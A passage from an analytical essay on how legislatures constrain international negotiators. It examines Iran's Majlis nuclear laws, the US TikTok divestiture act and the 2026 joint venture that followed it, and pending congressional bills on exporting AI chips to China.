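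Obama's decision to avoid ratification made the nuclear deal less durable, but the difference is easy to exaggerate because presidents can also withdraw from treaties. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate. A treaty backed by 67 senators would still have given Trump more opponents in his own party, and its sanctions relief might have been written into law instead of depending on waivers. But 58 senators had opposed the terms Obama obtained. A treaty would have required terms that Iran might have refused, so his realistic alternative may have been no agreement.

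The larger harm was to the next negotiation. *Communication dated 29 January 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (IAEA, 2021) reproduces a note in which Iran counted 802 people and organisations that the agreement had freed from sanctions and the United States had since sanctioned again. When talks on reviving the agreement began that year, Iran asked for a guarantee that another president would not withdraw, but President Biden could promise only for his own term. Iran was asking for protection against what the senators had warned of in 2015, a warning Zarif had dismissed at the time as legally wrong.

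### Khamenei's published limits

In the first round of talks, the most visible constraint on the Iranian side was a list of limits that Khamenei announced in public. In July 2014 he said that Iran would eventually need 190,000 separative work units of enrichment capacity, roughly twenty times what it was then operating. In June 2015 he rejected restrictions lasting ten years or more, refused inspections of military sites, and demanded that economic sanctions end as soon as the governments signed. The Majlis, Iran's parliament, passed a bill with similar demands, but only after dropping its claim to a veto over the agreement and leaving that power to the Supreme National Security Council, which includes the president, senior ministers and commanders, the heads of parliament and the judiciary, and Khamenei's representatives.

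The 2015 nuclear agreement met few of the limits Khamenei had publicly set. It left Iran with about 5,000 working centrifuges for ten years, with a total capacity of about 5,000 separative work units a year, and capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent for fifteen years. The main sanctions relief came six months after the agreement was announced, once inspectors had confirmed that Iran had done its part. Inspectors could also ask to visit suspicious military sites. Iran did keep enrichment on its own soil, but American negotiators had already accepted that in outline in 2013, before Khamenei announced most of his limits.

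Khamenei's limits were public and specific, as Singh's had been, but Khamenei could revise them himself, whereas Singh would have had to answer to Parliament for crossing his. Some members of the Majlis threatened to block the finished agreement. According to Mehdi Khalaji in The Washington Institute's *Iran’s New Nuclear Law*, Khamenei sent word that the Majlis should approve it quickly, and it did so in less than 20 minutes, with some members not having read the agreement.

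Ali Larijani, then the speaker of parliament, had presented this obedience as an advantage. A week after the senators' letter, he told reporters that an agreement would face no such problem in Iran, because the government and parliament worked together and "all are under the supervision of the leader". A negotiator who promises such reliability cannot also credibly claim that a domestic veto might block the deal.

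### The law of December 2020

The Majlis changed its approach after the American withdrawal. On 1 December 2020, four weeks after Biden won the presidential election, it passed a bill titled "Strategic Action Plan to Lift Sanctions and Protect Iranian Nation's Interests". According to Henry Rome's *Iran's Misunderstood Nuclear Law*, published by the Washington Institute, 251 of the 260 members present voted in favour. Israel had apparently killed Iran's leading nuclear scientist a few days earlier, which sped up the vote, but members had been working on the bill since June.

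The law ordered the government to begin enriching uranium to 20 per cent at once and to install about two thousand advanced centrifuges within a year. The bargaining device was Article 6, which required the government to stop all inspections beyond its basic safeguards agreement if Iran's partners in the 2015 agreement did not restore its oil sales and banking ties within two months. These included visits under the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors go to undeclared places at short notice. Officials who refused to carry out the law could face criminal penalties. Some of the law's targets came from the Supreme Leader. Its first two articles cite his conditions for the 2015 agreement and his figure of 190,000 units, according to the translation in The Iran Primer's *New Iran Law Accelerating Enrichment*.

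Abolfazl Amouei, a member of the Majlis committee on national security, said in Financial Tribune's *Lawmakers Defend Law to Ramp Up Nuclear Activities* that parliament had passed the law to ramp up nuclear activities "with the aim of pressing western countries to return to their commitments". Iran Times (2020) reported that the new speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, stressed that the law left room for talks. A government spokesman replied that the measures would make sanctions permanent.

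President Hassan Rouhani opposed the bill and told the Majlis to let the government do its job. His foreign minister, Zarif, nevertheless used the law as leverage. He said that he disliked it but had to implement it, and that the remedy was "very easy" because the United States and Europe could return to full compliance. This is close to the classic form of the tactic. Two months later, Iran's mission in Vienna told the IAEA in a note that the law was a "calibrated strategic reaction" and part of a broader strategy. This weakened Zarif's position, because governments do not usually describe a constraint they resent as part of their strategy.

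Rome compared the law with what the government then did.

| What the law required | What the government did |
|---|---|
| End extra inspections after two months without sanctions relief | Agreed with the IAEA in February 2021 to keep cameras running, with the footage withheld until a new deal |
| Restart a heavy-water reactor at Arak and design a second | Worked on Arak in 2023 with the design that the 2015 agreement had approved |
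| Meet peaceful needs for uranium above 20 per cent | Enriched to 60 per cent from April 2021, after sabotage at its Natanz plant |
| Install about 1,000 centrifuges of each of two advanced types | Enriched with far more than that |

The government broke the law by cooperating more than it allowed when it wanted to keep talks going, and did more than the law required when it wanted to retaliate. Rome concluded that the law was not the main cause of Iran's nuclear decisions.

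The sanctions relief did not come within the two months, or later. The uranium added to Iran's bargaining strength for a while, because each month without an agreement left Iran closer to a weapon. But it also gave Israel and the United States a reason to attack. Shortly before the Israeli strikes of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a level the law had not specified.

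### The 2025 law on inspectors

Israel began striking Iran a day after the IAEA's board declared the country in breach of its obligations, and the United States joined by attacking enrichment sites. On 25 June the Majlis voted to suspend cooperation with the agency. JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency* gives the vote as 221 of the 223 members present. President Masoud Pezeshkian put the law into effect a week later. It barred inspectors from entering Iran until the security of the country's nuclear sites and peaceful activities was guaranteed.

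The Majlis left it to the Supreme National Security Council to decide when this condition had been met. The Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA* describes the law's bans on new cameras, access and reporting, and treats this delegation as crucial. Schelling's tactic works only if the negotiator cannot release himself from the commitment, but the Majlis gave that power to the body that directs the negotiators.

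Abbas Araghchi, by then foreign minister, quickly used the flexibility. The day after the law took effect, he wrote that Iran remained committed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would channel its cooperation through the Council, according to The Irish Times' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025). Nine days later he said that Iran planned to cooperate with the agency despite the law, and in September he agreed on a procedure for renewed inspections. The arrangement collapsed that autumn after Britain, France and Germany brought back United Nations sanctions. The law did not secure the assurance against further attack that Iran had wanted, and in February 2026 Israel and the United States went to war with Iran.

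### War and talks in 2026

The attackers killed Khamenei and thousands of other people. A ceasefire followed in April, and in mid-June the two governments signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to negotiate a final deal. Trump and Vice President JD Vance signed for the United States, and Ghalibaf, still the speaker of the Majlis, signed for Iran (Turan, 2026, *US, Iran signed deal to end war, reopen Strait of Hormuz*). Ghalibaf had defended the 2020 law as a way to get sanctions lifted, and now he was negotiating their removal himself. In Putnam's terms, he belonged to both Level I and Level II.

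The memorandum committed the United States to more than a president can deliver alone. In the text that an American official read to reporters, the United States undertook to end all its sanctions on a schedule to be agreed in the final deal (Brennan, El-Bawab and Shalvey, 2026, *Iran live updates*). But Congress had imposed many of them by law, and the review law of 2015 states that only Congress can end those permanently. The United States also promised to impose no new sanctions, according to the passage quoted in Common Dreams' *As Full MOU Text Revealed, Trump Justifies Ending War*. In 2013, Obama's negotiators had made that promise only on behalf of the administration.

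The White House sent Congress the text of the interim agreement a day after Trump signed it (*Text of interim US-Iran agreement sent to Congress*, The News International, 2026). Lawmakers attacked it for giving away billions of dollars while doing little to limit the nuclear programme, and Iranian state television covered their criticism in *‘Full capitulation’ to Iran* (Press TV, 2026). Trump could have cited this anger to ask for stricter nuclear terms, but the talks did not last long enough to show whether that would have helped him. Meanwhile, a spokesman for the Iranian negotiators denied that Iran had made any new commitment on inspections and said that cooperation would continue under the existing framework (*Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision*, Press TV, 2026).

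The memorandum collapsed in July because the governments disagreed over control of the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil. Neither legislature caused the collapse. Iran tried to make ships follow a route that it controlled, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. In September, American and Iranian envoys exchanged messages through mediators in New York. Al-Monitor's *Hope for progress after US, Iran hold first shuttle talks in months* (2026) described this as the first such contact since the collapse. Qatar mediated another round that ended in early November without a breakthrough.

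Members of the Majlis then became more outspoken. On 15 November the spokesman of its national security committee said negotiations were over and Iran had nothing to discuss beyond seven conditions, according to Report.az's *Iranian parliament announces end of talks with US* (2026). Ghalibaf repeated the conditions in parliament a week later. Iran's demands include an end to the blockade, sanctions relief and the release of frozen funds. But on 29 November Araghchi said an Iranian plan to reopen the strait within two days was still on offer, according to Asianet Newsable's *Araghchi Stresses Iran Two-Day Proposal Still on the Table for US*. On 1 December a Qatari official said contacts with all parties were continuing, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

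Inspections have not resumed at the bombed sites. The IAEA reported in November that it had lost track of the highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier. Iran told the agency that inspectors could not return while Trump continued to threaten it, and a senior lawmaker called the request to visit the sites "entirely unreasonable" (Press TV, *Tehran rejects IAEA’s ‘entirely unreasonable’ inspection of bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Both explanations match the condition in the 2025 law, though Iran would have had the same reason to refuse without the law.

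### Can the Majlis tie anyone's hands?

The best evidence that the Majlis's 2020 nuclear law could block an agreement comes from the last weeks of Rouhani's presidency. In July 2021 his spokesman said that a committee of the Supreme National Security Council had found the draft agreement from the Vienna talks, which would have lifted most sanctions, incompatible with the law. Iran International's *Iran National Security Council Refused Draft Nuclear Deal* reports this and Rouhani's claim that he could have had an agreement in March but for the law. Rouhani was about to leave office and had a motive to blame the Majlis. Iran International later pointed out that the Vienna talks began only in April, so his date makes sense only if he had already reached an understanding in private.

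If the spokesman's account is accurate, the law stopped a deal that the president and his foreign minister wanted, because the Council chose to apply it. Five months earlier, the government had kept the IAEA's cameras running under the Council's authority, although many lawmakers thought this illegal. So the law could bind Rouhani but not the men above him. Khamenei's support then kept it in force. JURIST's *Iran supreme leader defends law stalling nuclear talks* (2024) reports that he defended the law before members of the Majlis in July 2024, with Pezeshkian in the room.

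A leader in this position benefits from an outspoken parliament even if it cannot overrule him. Khalaji thinks Khamenei often let the president and the Majlis fight in public because it weakened both and spared him responsibility for policies that might fail. When an Iranian negotiator says that the Majlis will not allow something, he may mean that the Supreme Leader will not, which would be a real limit, or he may be bluffing. Majlis votes do not help a foreign government tell which, because members vote by large majorities for whatever the leadership has approved, including the 2015 agreement.

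American officials have mostly refused to treat the Majlis as a constraint. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called the 2020 law "the regime's latest ploy" and urged other governments not to reward it with concessions. He opposed the 2015 agreement, so he would probably have said the same of a genuine constraint. Rome reached a similar conclusion from the record of implementation, advising Western officials in 2023 that neither the law nor a successor to it would limit what Iran could concede, and that Iran cared more about being able to reverse its concessions. In June 2026 American officials relied on performance instead, telling reporters that they would release frozen money in phases tied to verifiable milestones.

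This scepticism can go too far. Rouhani was evidently not free to sign in 2021. The Americans needed to know what Khamenei and the Council wanted, and the debates in the Majlis were at best indirect evidence of that.

His death could change this. A new leader with less authority might find it harder to quiet the Majlis in 20 minutes, and a parliamentary majority might then become a limit in its own right. So far, members have not claimed that power. In November 2026 they were discussing bills to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and one deputy called for a bomb but said the decision belonged to the Supreme Leader, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نائب إيراني*. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the national security committee, said the Majlis would urgently pass a withdrawal law once the country's leadership had decided on one. He said its role would be to provide "legal cover", as quoted in Kommersant's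 *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*.

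## The TikTok law and the 2025–2026 deal with China

Iran's parliament let the Supreme National Security Council decide when its 2025 law on inspectors no longer applied. The United States Congress tried to leave the president much less room in its 2024 TikTok law, which gave the Chinese company ByteDance about nine months to sell the American business of TikTok, its short-video app, or see the app banned. China already required ByteDance to get a government licence to export TikTok's recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses which videos each user sees. Each government could therefore say that its law forbade what the other wanted most. ByteDance ended up with a minority stake in a new company that looks after American users' data, and it kept ownership of the algorithm.

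### What the two laws forbade

American officials feared that Chinese intelligence agencies could obtain data on TikTok's roughly 170 million American users, or that Beijing could use the app's algorithm to influence American politics. TikTok denied both. In 2023 ByteDance offered a plan called Project Texas, under which it would store American data in the United States, set up an independent board and let American officials examine its code. The plan did not satisfy politicians in Washington (Gordon, 2026, *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*).

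Congress responded with the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which became law on 24 April 2024. From 19 January 2025, the Act barred app stores from offering TikTok and hosting companies from supporting it unless ByteDance completed a "qualified divestiture". According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Foreign Adversary Apps*, the president had to apply two tests to a sale. It had to end a foreign adversary's control of the app, which in practice meant cutting ByteDance's stake to less than 20 per cent. It also had to rule out any "operational relationship" with the former owner, including cooperation on running a recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data.

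The president could postpone the deadline once, by no more than 90 days. To do so he had to certify to Congress that a path to a sale existed, that the parties had made significant progress, and that binding agreements were in place.

TikTok sued, arguing that the Act violated the right to free speech. According to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, the appeals court held that the government had justified the law even under a demanding standard of review. The Supreme Court upheld the Act on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline. On paper, the Act was the kind of constraint Schelling recommended, and Beijing could read it for itself instead of taking an American negotiator's word.

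China's rule dates from the first American attempt to force a sale. On 14 August 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to divest itself of Musical.ly, an app it had bought and merged into TikTok. Two weeks later, China's commerce and science ministries revised their list of technologies that companies may not export freely. The law firm White & Case identified a new restriction on "personalized information recommendation services" as a key part of the revision. When a reporter asked whether the commerce ministry meant to delay the sale of TikTok, its spokesman, Gao Feng, replied that the list did not target any specific firm, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2020).

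China's export rule was administrative. Ministries wrote the catalogue, which restricted the export of recommendation algorithms but did not ban it, so the government could approve a transfer whenever it chose. A Chinese negotiator could cite the rule to explain why a sale needed Beijing's consent, but not to claim that Beijing was unable to consent.

### A year of postponements

Joe Biden, who had one day left in office when the Act took effect, said that he would not enforce it (Fitzhenry, 2025, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment*). ByteDance briefly took TikTok offline and restored it after Trump promised more time. Trump ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the Act on his first day back in the White House and renewed the order four times, according to the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*, the last of these orders.

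| Order signed | Enforcement paused until |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 (120 days) |

The pauses lasted a year and four days after the Act took effect. The single extension Congress allowed would have ended by 19 April 2025. ByteDance did not sign binding agreements with investors until December 2025, so for most of that year Trump could not truthfully have certified that they existed.

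The Act stayed in force throughout. Trump instructed the Justice Department not to punish anyone for breaking it, and the September order extended this protection to everything companies had done since January. It also directed the Attorney General to write to the companies confirming that they had not violated the Act. According to the order, states and private parties could not enforce the Act because Congress had given the Attorney General sole authority to do so.

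### What officials said in Madrid

American and Chinese negotiators discussed TikTok during trade talks in Madrid, where they were also preparing a possible summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping. On 15 September 2025, two days before the third pause was due to end, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a framework for the app's ownership. He said the commercial terms were settled (Boak and Naishadham, 2025, *Scott Bessent says Trump and China have the framework*).

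The Chinese officials spoke more about law than the Americans did. Vice Premier He Lifeng said China would review the export of TikTok's technology according to its laws and regulations (statement reproduced in Chinese by the newsletter Sinocism). Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of China's internet regulator, said the two sides had reached a basic consensus on entrusting American user data and content security to an outside operator, and on licensing the algorithm. Wang added that the government would "examine and approve" the technology exports and licences involved (CGTN, 2025).

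Jamieson Greer, the United States Trade Representative, told reporters that the team wanted "a deal that is fair for the Chinese" and that also respected American security concerns (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). He did not say in these remarks that Congress had ruled anything out. But that month a spokesperson for the House committee on China told Politico that any agreement had to include "a fully decoupled algorithm", as quoted in *TikTok deal is done; Trump wants praise while users fear MAGA tweaks*. An American negotiator could have cited that demand as a limit on what he could concede, as Carter's negotiators had cited the Senate.

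Beijing's minimum demand was easier to identify. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a group of academic researchers, cites a Financial Times report in which an unnamed Asian investor described a "licensing deal" as China's bottom line. One investor's account is weak evidence, but Wang's public statement and the final terms are consistent with it.

Ten days after Madrid, Trump determined that the framework would be a qualified divestiture once the parties had signed the detailed agreements. He reasoned that ByteDance would own less than 20 per cent of the new company, which would operate the algorithm, decide on content and keep sensitive data with an American cloud provider.

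### Who controls what

The deal closed on 23 January 2026, the day the last pause expired. It created TikTok USDS Joint Venture, while TikTok's other American companies stayed with ByteDance.

| Matter | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Shares in the joint venture | Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX, 15 per cent each; affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors, 30.1 per cent; ByteDance, 19.9 per cent; other investors, about 5 per cent |
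| Board | Seven directors, most of them American; one is TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew |
| American users' data | The joint venture, which stores it in Oracle's American cloud |
| Ownership of the algorithm | ByteDance, which licenses it to the joint venture |
| Training and running the algorithm | The joint venture, which retrains it on American data; Oracle helps to check the code |
| Rules on content | The joint venture |
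| Advertising, online sales and links to the global app | American companies that ByteDance owns |

Oracle is an American software company, Silver Lake an American investment firm and MGX an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. Caixin Global (2026) lists the main shareholdings, and the joint venture's announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, describes the division of tasks. The "nearly one-third" held by ByteDance's existing backers includes money from American firms, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance is the largest single shareholder.

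The announcement says that the joint venture will secure and retrain the algorithm, but not who owns the algorithm. Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) relies on a December memo from Chew to staff, which said that ByteDance would keep the intellectual property and license it for a fee. Gordon cites a Bloomberg report that the fee could reach half of the joint venture's American profits. Vance had valued the deal at roughly $14 billion, which Gordon calls surprisingly low for an app with so many American users.

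The public terms leave open how far the joint venture can depart from ByteDance's design. In a letter to the venture's chief executive, Markey (2026) asked whether ByteDance had handed over a single copy of the code or would keep supplying and supervising it. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* concludes that Oracle can audit the algorithm but cannot block updates that originate in ByteDance's intellectual property. In 2024 a Justice Department official told a court that TikTok had about two billion lines of code, which Oracle estimated would take three years to review. Markey also warned that if ByteDance hid a manipulation in an urgent security update, the joint venture would have to either install it unchecked or leave users exposed while checking it.

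Senator Markey, who had attacked the Indian fuel reserve as a representative, called the licence "the exact type of ongoing relationship" that Congress had tried to prohibit. He had opposed the Act and wanted TikTok to stay online, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate what the Act required. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group that favours a hard line on China, also judged that the arrangement probably broke American law (FDD, 2026). The administration's best defence is that an American-run company now operates the algorithm, so ByteDance no longer cooperates in running it. That defence would be more persuasive if ByteDance had delivered the code once and then withdrawn, but whether it did is unclear because the parties have not published the licence.

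### Did the law force a sale?

There is evidence that the Act gave American negotiators leverage. Trump's order of August 2020, which rested on his own powers, had produced no sale by the time Congress acted. Under Project Texas, ByteDance had offered to change how it handled data but not to give up ownership. After Congress passed the Act and the Supreme Court upheld it, ByteDance gave up four-fifths of the new company. It kept 19.9 per cent, just below the Act's limit, which is hard to explain unless the limit mattered to the negotiators.

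Postponing enforcement left some pressure in place. Companies that carried the app were relying on a president's promise not to prosecute, which a successor could withdraw. They therefore had a reason to want a formal finding that the sale complied with the law, which required a completed deal.

But the company in which ByteDance sold its majority stake has a narrow role. Trivium China concludes that "ByteDance didn't give up much" by ceding control of it. It adds that ByteDance got better terms than Apple accepted in China, where a local government owns the data centre that holds Chinese customers' data. On the algorithm, Beijing's main concern, the deal followed the terms Wang described in Madrid rather than the text of the Act.

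Beijing had good reason to conclude that a deadline set by Congress binds only if the president wants it to. By the time of the Madrid talks, three deadlines had passed or were about to pass without a ban. Trump also made his preference plain, even in the title of his September order, which begins "Saving TikTok". Chinese negotiators could expect another extension if they refused to give up the algorithm. In the earlier calculation about bluffing, each missed deadline lowers the probability that the other side assigns to the next one being enforced. Chinese officials instead credited the consensus to market rules and respect for companies' wishes, so Beijing's reasoning has to be inferred from the dates and the terms.

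Strict enforcement might not have produced a better sale. Congress had demanded that ByteDance have no part in running the algorithm, and Beijing apparently would not let ByteDance do more than license it. If both had insisted, the two win-sets would not have overlapped and the app would have shut down. Markey thought the Act could only have led to a shutdown. A ban would have met the security concern without transferring anything to American owners. Trump got a deal by accepting less than the statute required, much as the European Commission could reach the Blair House agreement once France had lost its veto.

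### Why the president could set the law aside

The Act did not meet the condition that an executive must be unable to waive the constraint, although its clause on extensions, read alone, appears to. Congress left the finding on divestiture to the president and enforcement to his Attorney General, so Trump could suspend the ban by not enforcing it and end it by declaring that ByteDance had complied. The ownership limit survived because anyone could check that ByteDance's 19.9 percent stake was below 20 percent. The prohibition on an operational relationship required a judgement, which Trump made in favour of the deal he wanted.

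The Hyde Act held up better, although the president at the time was just as eager for an agreement with India. To break its limits on enrichment and reprocessing equipment, the executive would have had to issue licences that Congress had forbidden, whereas it broke the TikTok Act merely by declining to prosecute. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that a law constrains a negotiator more when it forbids something the executive itself would have to do than when the executive must enforce it against others.

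Beijing's constraint was formally even weaker, since its own officials issued the licences, yet the final deal respected it, which the formal condition cannot explain. The Chinese government wanted the outcome that its rule protected, and Trump did not much mind whether ByteDance kept the algorithm. The rule gave Beijing the power to refuse, which is useful even to a government that is free to agree, if the other side believes it will refuse.

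Congress has so far responded with questions rather than new legislation. In July 2026 the Justice Department decided that a 2022 law banning TikTok from federal devices no longer applied to the restructured app, according to CBS News' *DOJ says it's no longer illegal to download TikTok on federal devices*. Hindustan Times' editorial *Trump, TikTok and Federal Devices* objected that the law also covered any successor service that ByteDance had developed. The White House budget office lifted the device ban in August anyway. That month TikTok withdrew from a session of the House committee on China, according to Kommersant's *The Information*. The Information reported that the joint venture's security chief, Will Farrell, is now due to answer the committee's questions about Chinese influence on the algorithm at a public round table on 15 December. Reuters' *TikTok participera à une réunion de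 la Chambre des représentants américaine* relayed the report but could not confirm it.

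## Congress and AI chip exports, 2025–2026

President Trump suspended the TikTok ban by telling the Justice Department not to enforce it. His power over AI chips comes instead from licensing, since companies need a licence from his officials to send the most advanced ones to China. By early December 2026 Congress was close to passing a package that would take away part of that power. The package would also give the Netherlands and Japan a few months to match American limits on exports of chipmaking machines, and would apply those limits to their companies if they did not.

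### What a president can sell

The Commerce Department decides which chips need an export licence and whether to grant each licence, without a vote in Congress. A president can therefore offer a foreign government access to chips during a negotiation, withhold it, or withdraw it later.

In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies the chance to buy AI chips before chipmakers could send them to China. Banks wanted it included in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reported in Bloomberg a year later that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, led a lobbying campaign against the act with White House backing. The final bill did not include the act.

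In December 2025 the administration also agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained off limits. The United States was to receive 25 per cent of the revenue, according to *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in Singapore's *Business Times*. It is unclear whether Beijing gave up anything in return, and the president seems to have bargained more with Nvidia than with the Chinese government.

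*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had licensed the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Tencent was to get 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000; the Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. Nvidia said the licences had attracted little interest, and it later stopped selling H200s to China. If Chinese companies did not much want the H200, permission to buy it was a weak concession to offer Beijing.

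### Three bills and the defence bill

By April 2026, members of both parties had introduced three bills on chips. Congress had not published their final wording by 4 December, so the table gives the main terms as Eastland and The Business Times described them that week.

| Bill | Main terms | What the executive would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | No sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern"; no use of such chips by Chinese firms through data centres abroad; Congress can block other licences | Refuse licences |
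| Chip Security Act | Advanced chips sent abroad must have location tracking or inventory monitoring | Write the rule and enforce it |
| MATCH Act | Allies that make chipmaking machines get time to match American controls; after that, American controls apply to their companies | Negotiate, then impose controls on foreign firms |

Eastland reports that the AI OVERWATCH Act's ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues say the ban was permanent in the version that circulated in November. Under an 18-month ban, a president could still offer Beijing Blackwell chips for delivery after it expired, but under a permanent one he could offer only to ask Congress for a repeal.

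The bill would also let Congress block licences for chips that the ban does not cover, the way it can block arms sales. The president notifies Congress of a large arms sale, and Congress can pass a resolution against it, which he can veto. If the final text follows that model closely, a president with 34 loyal senators could still license H200s over a majority's objections, much as Obama could have saved the Iran agreement.

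Industry groups objected most to the Chip Security Act. According to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), they told congressional leaders in September that the Act would undermine American diplomacy by making American products look untrustworthy. Nvidia belongs to one of the groups and had a commercial interest in this argument, but foreign buyers may well dislike chips that report their location to Washington. Nvidia and others had also doubted that tracking was technically feasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas data-centre companies to install its own software for locating chips.

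The bills had broad support long before the events of November. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026. The committee advanced the MATCH Act on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the defence bill would carry all three bills. The difficult stage was the last one, where the GAIN AI Act had failed, when leaders from both houses merge their versions and the White House lobbies for changes.

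The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported including chip restrictions in the final bill. Party control of Congress was about to change, which gave Republican leaders a reason to settle the terms before January.

On 1 December, in closed testimony to Congress, Huang acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had reached China. Two days later Senator Tim Scott, the chairman of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills needed to enter the final package. As of mid-October, the full House had passed its own version of the package, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). When Eastland reported Scott's decision, neither house had voted on the merged bill, which would also need the president's signature. Leaders expected to release its text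 within days.

### Beijing as a buyer

Carter could tell Panama that 67 senators had to accept the canal treaty, and he could still offer that treaty. A ban on chip sales constrains a president differently because it takes away something Beijing might have made concessions to get. A bill that has not yet passed could still help him if he can say that Congress will impose the ban unless China makes a concession that lets him stop it.

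A small calculation shows when that threat is worth something. Suppose access to a class of chips is worth 100 to Beijing. Suppose also that Beijing sees a 60 per cent chance of getting access without conceding anything, because the chipmakers are lobbying Washington for the same sales. A firm promise of access is then worth at most 40 to Beijing. With a bill pending, Beijing also has to consider how likely a ban is with and without a deal. The most it would concede is

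100 × (1 − chance of a ban after a deal) − 60 × (1 − chance of a ban without one).

| State of the bill | Chance of a ban without a deal | Chance of a ban after a deal | Most Beijing would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bill | 0% | 0% | 40 |
| The president will stop it in any case | 10% | 0% | 46 |
| The president will stop it only for a deal | 90% | 10% | 84 |
| The president probably cannot stop it | 90% | 90% | 4 |
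| Enacted | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A pending bill is most useful to the president when it will probably pass unless he intervenes, and he is able and willing to stop it in return for a deal. Beijing has little reason to make concessions if he would stop the bill anyway. If he cannot stop it, Beijing would be making concessions for chips that it will probably never receive.

In 2025 the White House helped to remove the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill with no visible Chinese concession, and soon afterwards it licensed H200 chip sales to China. Chinese officials could reasonably have concluded that Trump would resist such bills to protect American chip sales, whatever China did. That would have made it harder for him to use the next bill as a threat.

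The three bills may have been closer to the third row in September 2026, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington. Senate Republicans had agreed to carry them, but the final negotiations were at least two months away, and the White House had won at that stage before. Trump could have offered Xi his help in removing or softening them. Neither Roll Call's report on the visit nor Eastland's account of the final bargaining in Congress mentions any American official citing the bills to the Chinese, though officials may have done so in private.

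The senators who wanted the bills did not describe them as leverage for the president. On the day of the Roll Call report, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said that Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". Senator Elizabeth Warren said that legislation should set AI export policy, instead of talks between the administration and China that included technology executives. In reply, a White House spokesman criticised the Biden administration's record and called Trump's controls the strictest in modern history. He did not mention the bills as a constraint. To cite Congress in Beijing, Trump would have had to describe as immovable a position that his own spokesman was disputing.

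By December the bills were close to the fourth row. Leaders of both parties supported them, and Trump could hardly promise Beijing that he would block them, because he would have had to veto the whole defence bill.

Once the ban is law, the president probably cannot evade it as easily as he did the TikTok Act, because selling Blackwell chips to China would require his Commerce Department to issue licences that Congress had forbidden. The Hyde Act limits exports of enrichment equipment in the same way.

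The loss of leverage would be smaller than the table suggests if Beijing already thought the chips were not for sale. Trump has repeatedly said China should not be able to buy Blackwells or Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, but Chinese officials may not have believed him, since Huang had persuaded him to allow H200 sales in 2025. The ban would still leave Trump with older chips to license, subject to whatever review Congress adds.

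How much China wants American chips is also uncertain. The main argument against the bills, which Huang repeated in his December testimony, is that keeping Nvidia out gives the Chinese company Huawei a protected home market where it can improve its own chips. If Beijing values that protection, access to American chips is worth less than 100 to it, and the figures in each row of the table would be smaller. But Chinese AI developers were renting restricted chips in data centres abroad until the Commerce Department moved to stop it in November, so some Chinese firms evidently still wanted them.

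An enacted ban would also help the president in a situation Schelling described. If Beijing demands Blackwells in exchange for some other agreement, he can point to a public law that he cannot waive, and the Chinese negotiators must ask for something else or go without. This helps only if China wants the other agreement enough to accept it without the chips. If China mainly wanted the chips, the ban rules out a deal the president might have welcomed. Humphreys warned that a smaller win-set can have this effect.

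### A deadline for the Netherlands and Japan

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) uses American law as a threat against allies. Chipmakers print circuits with machines from a few companies, chiefly ASML in the Netherlands, and Japan's Tokyo Electron makes other essential tools. Washington already restricts its own toolmakers, but Chinese chipmakers can turn to allied suppliers for equipment that American firms may not sell them. Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsored the Senate version in April.

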